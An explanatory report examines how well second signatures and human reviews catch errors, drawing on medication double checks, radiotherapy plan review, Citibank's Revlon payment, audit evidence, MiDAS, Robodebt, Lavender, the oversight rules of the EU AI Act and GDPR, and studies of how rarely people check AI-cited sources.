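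The policy left the double check optional for the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins. Nurses asked for one on 416 of these doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The adjusted odds of an error were 29 per cent lower, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so a primed check can still be useful. When a nurse asks for a check because she is unsure of a dose, her colleague probably looks harder. Nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in other ways.

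The checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

### The steps that nurses leave out

At a British children's hospital covered by Zhao and colleagues' review, observers divided the double-checking process into 15 steps. Nurses double-checked 11 of them at least 90 per cent of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation in only about 30 per cent of cases. That is the step that takes the second nurse back to the inputs, because it requires the prescription and the child's weight. It also takes longer than comparing a name or an expiry date, which takes a few seconds, and is harder to do with someone waiting.

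*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, also found that nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors checked selectively, performing a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Forty-eight per cent checked the dosage, and fewer than 30 per cent performed any of the other items.

Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no colleague free among the reasons. Some nurses skip the check when they know the drug or the patient well, and junior nurses can be reluctant to challenge a senior. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checking as a way to meet the two-signature requirement. One nurse explained why she did not repeat the whole process for a familiar medicine by saying "it was right on Wednesday,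 it's still right today". This holds as long as Wednesday's dose was right and neither the prescription nor the child's condition has changed since.

Two nurses may discuss the step that contains an error and still not notice it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. The nurses' double check covered the step containing the error in 14 cases, but they missed it, and in the other 15 they did not discuss that step. The nurses in the first 14 cases resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

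### Trials of the independent check

The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. According to Zhao and colleagues, only three of the studies it covered were of good quality. One linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. Most of the studies that compared the two methods did not establish whether the checks were independent.

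Two simulations give more direct evidence. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned emergency and intensive care nurses to check medicines alone or in pairs. According to ISMP's summary, nurses detected a wrong vial in 54 per cent of single checks and all double checks, but detected a dosing error in only 9 per cent of single checks and 33 per cent of double checks. The dosing error may have been harder to detect because a nurse can see a wrong vial by reading its label, but has to work out the dose to know that it is wrong.

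*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, is the first to compare a properly independent check with a single one. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, with each pair using both methods in random order. They gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

| Nurses | Errors found by a single check | Errors found by an independent double check |
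|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The overall improvement is barely statistically significant, and it came entirely from the experienced nurses. The fall among early-career nurses could be due to chance. The independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The double check also found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would. A single nurse missed 33.7 per cent of errors. If the two nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss about 11 per cent (33.7 per cent of 33.7 per cent), but the pairs missed 22 per cent. One explanation is that some errors were hard for everybody. The results would fit if every nurse missed the same fifth or so of the errors and 17 per cent of the rest. The other explanation is that nurses check less carefully when a colleague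 is also checking, and the trial found evidence of that too.

These results come from a laboratory where more than half the doses offered a chance to find an error. Errors on a ward are less predictable, so nurses there may be less alert. They may also do primed checks even where the hospital requires independent ones, as happened at the Sydney hospital.

### Pharmacists and the missing alert

A hospital pharmacist traditionally checks a prescription against the patient's other illnesses, laboratory results and medicines before approving it. Some hospitals now use machine learning to rank prescriptions by risk first, so that pharmacists concentrate on the doubtful ones. Some systems also suppress alerts that they classify as low risk.

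Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) argue in *When Silence Signals Safety* that pharmacists may come to read the absence of an alert as approval. A pharmacist may then sign off on a prescription without comparing it with anything. The risk can grow unnoticed because prescribing habits and patient populations change while the model behind the alerts still relies on older data. Its sensitivity may fall, but pharmacists would still see most prescriptions pass, as they would if it were working well.

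Their editorial contains no data. The prescribing experiment with medical students supports part of the argument, since the students looked up a dangerous medicine far less often when the system failed to warn them. Pharmacists have more training than students, and a system that sorts prescriptions well would free them to examine the difficult ones thoroughly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous prescriptions the software puts in the low-risk pile, which a hospital can learn only by having pharmacists fully review a sample of that pile.

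### Checking a radiotherapy plan

Radiotherapy staff cannot tell by looking at the patient whether the machine is delivering the right dose, so they check the plan before treatment starts. A doctor prescribes a dose and outlines the tumour on a scan. A planner uses software to arrange the beams, and the software calculates how long each beam must run, in monitor units, which measure the machine's output.

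An independent dose calculation repeats the software's calculation with a different program or by hand. For one simple beam it is a division:

monitor units = prescribed dose ÷ (dose per monitor unit under reference conditions × field factor × depth factor).

The field factor corrects for the size of the beam, and the depth factor for the tissue it passes through. Suppose the doctor prescribes a dose of 200 centigray for one session. If the machine delivers 1 centigray per monitor unit under reference conditions, and the factors are 1.02 and 0.78, the beam needs about 251 monitor units. If the planning software gave 280, the physicist would look for a fault because of the 11 per cent gap.

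The second calculation uses its own formula and usually its own data about the machine, but it takes the prescribed dose, beam shape and tumour depth from the original plan. If the doctor meant to prescribe 150 centigray, or the planner used another patient's scan, both calculations will still give 251. "Independent" here refers to the software. The equivalent in the payroll example is redoing the multiplication on another calculator with the clerk's 39 hours.

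A plan review covers more of the inputs. A physicist who did not make the plan compares it with the prescription, the scan and the settings sent to the treatment machine. The physicist can find mismatches between these, but may be unable to tell if the doctor outlined the tumour in the wrong place.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, used one institution's reports of potentially serious near misses to measure how well the review works. They judged that it had found or could have found 180 of the 356 errors that arose before the review. Of these, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38 per cent). The most productive check was of the position of the isocentre, the point where the beams converge. The true detection rate may be lower, because the reports could not include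 errors that nobody noticed.

### Three approvals for one Citibank payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent nearly $900 million instead, almost all of it the bank's own money, as if Revlon were repaying a loan that was not due until 2023. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in New York described what happened in a February 2021 ruling.

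Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. A few lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in another, and Revlon owed interest. The easiest way to pay the interest in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter a repayment of the whole loan. This released the interest to all the lenders. Staff then had to divert the principal, the sum originally borrowed, to an internal Citibank account called a wash account so that it stayed in the bank.

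A contractor's employee in India entered the transaction, a colleague there checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in the United States gave final approval. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary on the ruling, *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, describes the screen that controlled where the money went.

| Field on the screen | Setting needed to keep the principal in the bank | Setting entered |
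|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Internal account | Internal account |
| FRONT | Internal account | Default |
| FUND | Internal account | Default |

The employee had overridden the default payment instruction on the line marked PRINCIPAL and entered an internal account. Anyone checking that the principal was staying in the bank could see the right destination on that line. But according to the bank's manual, FRONT and FUND also had to point to the internal account. All three people believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough.

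When the checker asked the manager for approval, he said that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager repeated this in his approval. Like a correct read-back, the exchange confirmed that both of them understood the purpose of the payment, but it did not test whether the settings on the screen would achieve it. The manager also knew the expected answer before he looked at the screen, and one of the three fields matched it.

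A fourth approver with the same training would probably have changed little, because all three approvals rested on the same false belief about the software. That belief, rather than a mistyped number, was the common element in the formula for a shared input. Comparing the fields with the manual line by line would have exposed the mistake. So would checking whether the total about to leave the bank was plausible, since it was more than a hundred times the interest due. Flexcube warned the user that funds would leave the bank but did not show the amount. The staff meant to send the interest, so the warning also fitted the payment they thought they were making.

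Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some of the lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022.

### Reports that a company's systems produce

An auditor's signature on a company's accounts is meant to add an outside check to the company's internal approvals, but much of the evidence comes from the company's own computers. Suppose an auditor tests a year's sales by asking for a list of invoices, picking 50 and finding a delivery note for each. The auditor can't pick an invoice that was left off the list, and the amounts on the list could differ from those in the accounts. The audit standard AS 1105 therefore requires the auditor to test such a list, or the company's controls over it, before relying on it.

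The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and reports those in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Its *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026) lists 10 such audits among the 29 reviewed. In five of the 10, the firm had not sufficiently tested data or reports that it used in its own testing. This was one of the two most common faults, and inspectors cited AS 1105 more often than any other standard.

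In one case, a company recorded revenue based on its payroll costs. BDO used the company's payroll information to test the revenue but did not test whether that information was accurate. At another company, revenue depended on records of customer activity from several computer systems. The company had reported serious weaknesses in its controls over those systems, but BDO did not test the records enough.

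Auditors also rely on other people's reviews. At a financial company, BDO tested a control in which the company's staff reviewed loan data, but it did not test the part of the review that covered the accuracy of certain data. It then relied on the control to justify a smaller sample of loans. BDO's sign-off thus relied on the staff's, and neither the control test nor the small sample gave enough assurance about the loans.

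The inspectors found that in two of 22 audits, BDO's published report described procedures that the firm had not performed. An investor could not have known this from reading the signed report.

Audit firms' results differ widely. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the share of reviewed audits with insufficient evidence as 8 per cent for the four largest firms together in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. Grant Thornton's 2025 rate was 33 per cent. BDO's was 34 per cent, down from 60 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2023.

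The size of these improvements has drawn some doubt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the latest results astonishing. The regulator warns against comparing years or firms because it chooses most audits based on risk and changes its focus over time. The rates also cover every kind of missing evidence, so they do not show how often auditors failed to test a system's report.

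Accounts can be right even when audit evidence is missing. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but the inspectors see only the auditor's files and the company's public statements, and according to the BDO report they often cannot tell whether the accounts are misstated. If nobody tested the payroll data, the lack of a restatement does not show that the data were right.

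### When another signature helps

The sign-offs in hospitals, banks and audits differ in what the second person examines and in how much they already know.

| Sign-off | What the second person examines | Knows the expected answer first? | Error that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primed check of a medicine | The syringe or label the first nurse presents | Yes | Wrong dose calculation |
| Independent check of a medicine | Prescription, patient's weight and syringe | No | Wrong prescription or recorded weight |
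| Independent radiotherapy calculation | Beam settings and prescribed dose from the plan | Usually, but a program does the sum | Wrong prescription or scan |
| Citibank's final approval | The payment's purpose and a screen of settings | Yes | Settings that do not match the purpose |
| Audit based on an untested company report | Documents selected from the report | Often | Missing or inaccurate entries in the report |

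A second signature can also make the first person less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others share the task. The 2026 trial measured one form of it, social loafing, by comparing the errors each nurse found when checking alone with those the same nurse found as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses found 26 per cent more errors alone, so their second checker had to make up for that loss before the pair could do better than one nurse.

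In *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, an interview study of emergency staff, one nurse described the double check as a safeguard because the other nurse should be able to identify an error. If both nurses think this way, each relies on a check that the other has not done. The airport staff and the load control office relied on each other in much the same way to check the passenger count before the Qantas flight from Canberra.

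An organisation can reduce the effect by giving the second person a separate task. ISMP summarises a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors. The second nurses caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not specifically tell them to verify the patient's identity, and 80 per cent when it did. The instruction directed them to the patient's identification, a source independent of the first nurse.

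The second person must also be able to recognise an error and be free to object. Experienced nurses benefited from the independent check but early-career nurses did not, which supports the emergency staff's suggestion that the more experienced colleague should do the checking. However, a junior nurse may rely even more on a senior one. According to the 2026 trial report, training nurses to check well alone may do more for safety than requiring two of them for every medicine. For a short-staffed hospital, this may be the better use of five minutes, particularly where the second nurse would only confirm what the first has just said.

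## What must officials check before they approve an automated decision?

When a government agency uses software to decide who owes money, the law usually specifies which facts the decision must rest on. But an official can approve the software's answer without establishing those facts. Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia both approved answers without establishing how much a person had earned in a particular week or fortnight.

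### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. MiDAS compared unemployment claims with the wages employers had reported and flagged any discrepancy.

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what happened next in his December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days (14 for those who used paper), the agency's rules treated the silence as proof of deliberate deception. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, but the program could not assess it. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.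 If the claimant did not appeal, the agency could take the debt from tax refunds and wages.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants received benefits by the week. MiDAS could divide a quarter's wages equally among its weeks, a method that an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, calls "income spreading". Someone who worked in April and May and claimed benefits in June would then appear to have worked throughout June.

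One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. An examiner might have suspected that this figure was an average, since few hourly workers earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks. Cole argued that it was. But she also admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case does not show what she actually earned.

Staff worked on many cases without necessarily making the decision. In both of Cole's cases, an employee opened the file, and the program later moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. In another claimant's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But in the log, the decisions carried the program's label, "batch", and had gone through in seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

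Examiners who did decide a case used the same "logic trees" as the program, meaning the agency's branching rules for when to find fraud. Under those rules, a claimant who had not replied was found to have committed fraud, whether an examiner or the program applied them. The examiners were therefore repeating the program's calculation from the same input.

CSG, a consulting firm that worked on the project, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. Examiners would have had to send a case to a manager for approval only if they disagreed with MiDAS, which would have made disagreeing more work than agreeing. The agency instead automated many decisions outright.

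### What the state's review found

The state later reviewed the fraud findings. In an early count of 22,427 cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017), 93 per cent of those the computer had decided alone were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results.

| Who handled the original case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
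|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

*Cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the claimant had not appealed.*

Cases that an investigator had seen were wrong about half as often as cases that none had seen, but still more than four times in ten. The program did not refer cases to investigators at random, so the difference may not measure what the investigators contributed. The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

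The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures on why the agency reversed fraud findings in which staff had taken part. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter. In another 15 per cent, it reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it.

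By then, the agency had reversed about a third of the staff-involved findings it had reviewed because they relied on averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Many of these reversals show that the agency lacked proof, not that the claimant was innocent. An examiner in 2014 could have asked for the same breakdown, but would have had the same trouble getting it.

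According to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The employees had judged the results as a whole to be implausible, which a person reviewing one file at a time could not easily do. A month later the Department of Labor told the agency that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make fraud findings. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

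Michigan then passed a law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). Human verification alone would not have prevented the averaging, since the findings that staff had handled also relied on averaged wages. The ban on averaging deals with the input directly.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people will share a $20 million settlement. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court held two supervisors immune because it was not clearly established in law that the notices and appeal rights given to the four remaining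 plaintiffs were inadequate.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Income Compliance Program, commonly known as Robodebt, ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the law required the government to calculate each payment from what the person had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held a total from each employer, often for a whole year. The Robodebt program looked for differences between these totals and the earnings people had reported.

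A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) quotes its account of the calculation. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. That period was often the employment period the employer had stated. If the averaged amount was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the system treated the difference as a debt.

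Suppose a student works casual shifts in a shop from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, claiming no benefit. From January to June the shop has no work for her. She claims $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She stays on the shop's books, so the shop reports $26,000 for the full year. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules. The calculation then runs:

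- averaged earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due on those earnings: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight
- supposed debt: ($500 − $50) × 13 = $5,850.

She owes nothing, but an official who reviewed the debt would find every figure in order. The $26,000 matches the tax record, the tax record matches the shop's accounts, and the arithmetic is right. The size of the debt is also plausible, because someone who had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it would owe the same amount. To tell the two people apart, the official would need payslips or bank statements, which the calculation did not use.

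The department had the power to obtain those records. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the department instead left recipients to disprove their debts, often by finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Recipients who could not do so were left with the debt.

Income averaging gives the right answer for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the commission, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he warned about the flaw in 2017.

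Averaging could still have been a reason to make enquiries, but the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, objected to its use as proof. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding what someone was entitled to. The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019.

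### Approval of targets proposed by Lavender

If the press account is right, the least thorough review on record was of decisions to kill people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a military system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news sites. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza told him that the system used surveillance data to rate how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects in the early weeks of the war.

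According to the report, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the program right in about 90 per cent of them, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

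That plausibility check catches few of the errors the officers described. They said the program sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, or people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most men in these groups would have passed the check. To detect the mistake, the officer would have needed to find out who was using the phone.

The Israeli army rejected this description. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it was permitted to attack. It added that its directives require analysts to independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law.

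The army and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender was for. Their accounts of procedure are easier to reconcile, because the army described its written rules and the officers described what they did. The Sydney hospital had a similar gap, with a policy that required independent checks its nurses almost never made. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israel's digital targeting tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the concern about the inputs, but does not establish how long officers spent on each name.

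### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants, assess claims for public benefits and identify people from biometric data such as faces. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to Lavender. It might not apply to MiDAS or Robodebt either, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Judge Lawson described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

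Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
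- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These abilities mostly concern the output. An overseer who understands a score, knows its limits and is free to reject it may have all of them without having seen the application form the score was based on. Noticing anomalies could lead overseers back to the data, but the article does not require them to check it.

Under Article 26(4) of the Act, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must, to the extent that it controls the input data, make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This tests whether the organisation uses suitable kinds of data. A yearly income total might fail if the purpose is to decide a fortnightly payment. One applicant's mistyped salary would probably pass, because the field is relevant even though the number is wrong. The Act does not give the task of checking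 input data to the person who oversees individual decisions, so one office could approve the data source while another approves the scores.

Control over the data may also be unclear. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a checklist for complying with the Act. They describe a recruitment system that extracts information from a CV, converts it into numbers, scores the candidate and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to review. If the extraction step drops a job from someone's CV, the recruiter sees only a lower score, or does not see the candidate at all. The employer supplied the CV, but another company's language model may have produced the version the system scored. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing technical information along this chain can make it hard for the employer to maintain meaningful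 oversight.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system matches, for example, a face on a camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests independent checks, though the article does not say whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. If both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, their checks also rely on the same input. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

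None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, benefits and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

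### When human involvement counts as meaningful

European data protection law addresses how involved a person must be in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision.

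Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 rule that out. Oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes closer to requiring an input check than anything in Article 14. An official who saw only the student's averaged income would not have considered all the relevant data, because the fortnightly payslips were relevant and the department could have obtained them.

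In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to organisations that produce scores for others. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The rule can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the final decision.

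The guidelines leave open how much an official can realistically examine. In *Bias through Verifiability*, Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023) propose that a person's involvement should count as meaningful only if they can verify the output. This depends on how many steps verification takes, whether the reviewer is able and inclined to take them, and whether the setting allows it, for example by giving enough time. A strength in one condition cannot make up for a weakness in another. For example, an expert with unlimited time cannot verify a debt without payslips, and an official with 20 seconds can make little use of a complete file.

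They also describe reviewers who did not know which data a system used. American judges have consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It used more than 130 input variables, but the severity of the current crime was not one of them, and judges did not know this. A judge who assumed that the score already included severity would probably leave it out of their own assessment. Checking the values that went into the score would not have revealed the omission, so the judge needed the list of inputs.

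### Do oversight rules help?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. He also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed systems and vendors can shift responsibility to the official who signed. Hondrich and Ruschemeier borrow the term "moral crumble zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

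The Michigan review supports part of Green's case, since 44 per cent of the fraud findings that reached an investigator were later reversed. A hiring experiment also suggests that overseers can miss a consistent fault. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, had 260 people select applicants with the help of software in a simulated task. About 60 per cent of those who received biased scores did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. But participants changed the biased scores more often than the unbiased ones, so some apparently corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern.

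Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier extended the criticism to the AI Act in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that it makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of over-reliance, while much of the problem comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The experiments on automated aids give some reason to doubt that awareness is a remedy, because many participants who had been warned about errors still accepted them. Laux and Ruschemeier would keep human oversight, but they propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result.

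Others accept that people often fail as overseers and want to measure how often. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2025), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker treat oversight as a detection task, like looking for tumours on X-rays. This approach treats a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones as separate from their general readiness to object.

Suppose an agency gives two officials 100 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones. Both reject 60 of the wrong decisions. One also rejects 10 of the correct ones, while the other rejects 60. The standard measure is

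d′ = z(share of wrong decisions rejected) − z(share of correct decisions rejected),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first official scores about 1.5. The other scores 0, no better than tossing a weighted coin, although both caught the same number of errors. An agency that counted only the errors caught, or only how often officials overrode the machine, would rate them equally on the first count and prefer the worse one on the second.

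A test that plants errors for officials to find works only if somebody knows which decisions are wrong and the planted errors include faults in the inputs. A test that used Robodebt's averaged incomes as the correct answer would have marked an official correct for approving the student's debt. The agency would first have had to collect payslips for a sample of cases, which might well have exposed the fault before it tested any officials.

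Green proposes that before an agency puts an algorithm into use, it should have to justify using one at all and show that the planned form of oversight works. The agency would then submit its justification to public review. The main difference from the AI Act is that Green would have the agency hold back the system without this evidence, whereas the Act lets it proceed if the overseer has the required abilities on paper.

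In Michigan, investigators who applied the agency's rules to its data approved thousands of fraud findings. Two years later, other officials reviewed the same cases under a rule that averaged wages were not enough evidence, and reversed the findings. Humans reviewed the cases both times, and the biggest change was the evidence they needed before they could sign.

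## What do people check when an AI writes the text, the code or the request?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a legal brief, a change to a program or a request to delete a file. A person then decides whether to accept it. The inputs are often easier to get than payslips were for the officials who reviewed averaged incomes, since a cited page is usually one click away.

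| What the AI produces | Input | Stated result | What an input check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with sources | The cited pages, rulings or records | The answer and its citations | Opening the source and comparing it with the sentence |
| Code | The requirement and the existing program | The changed lines, a description and test results | Comparing the change with the requirement and the code around it |
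| Request to act | The instructions, files and web pages the AI has read | The proposed action | Finding out what led to the request and what it will affect |

### Clicks on cited pages

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some search results, with links to the pages it cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, about 18 per cent of their searches produced an Overview, and they clicked a cited source on about 1 per cent of their visits to results pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

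These figures record what people did in their own searches, but people may check an answer without clicking a link. Someone who looks up a film's release date may recognise the answer or not care much if it is wrong. The researchers also compared only the first three cited links with the next page each person visited. They collected the result pages in April, so some Overviews may have differed from the ones people saw. The true rate could be somewhat higher than 1 per cent.

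Chatbot users also often open no other web page during or after a conversation. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, used browser data from the United States and Britain for February 2026. Averaged across users, 34 per cent of sessions with an assistant included no other web page, and in another 18 per cent the person visited other pages only beforehand. So in about half of the sessions, nobody checked the answer on another web page, and the visits in the remaining sessions may not have been checks. The data leave out phone apps, and both authors work for Scrunch AI.

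People check more often in experiments, but still seldom. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a website ten questions each. The website returned short ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations, and hovering over a citation showed its web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and logged their mouse movements.

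| Study | Participants | What the researchers logged | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 adults doing their own searches | Click on a source cited in an Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people whose answers had citations | Use of the mouse to check a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging accuracy | Hover over a reference, or click on it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |

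The students rarely clicked even though their task was to assess the answers, and most of their satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to estimate a reliable click rate, and a mouse log doesn't show when a reader recognizes a site from the source's name.

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. They trusted answers with relevant links more than answers with random ones, but five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or begun to doubt it after seeing the link's address. Citations also raised trust in many answers whose sources nobody looked at.

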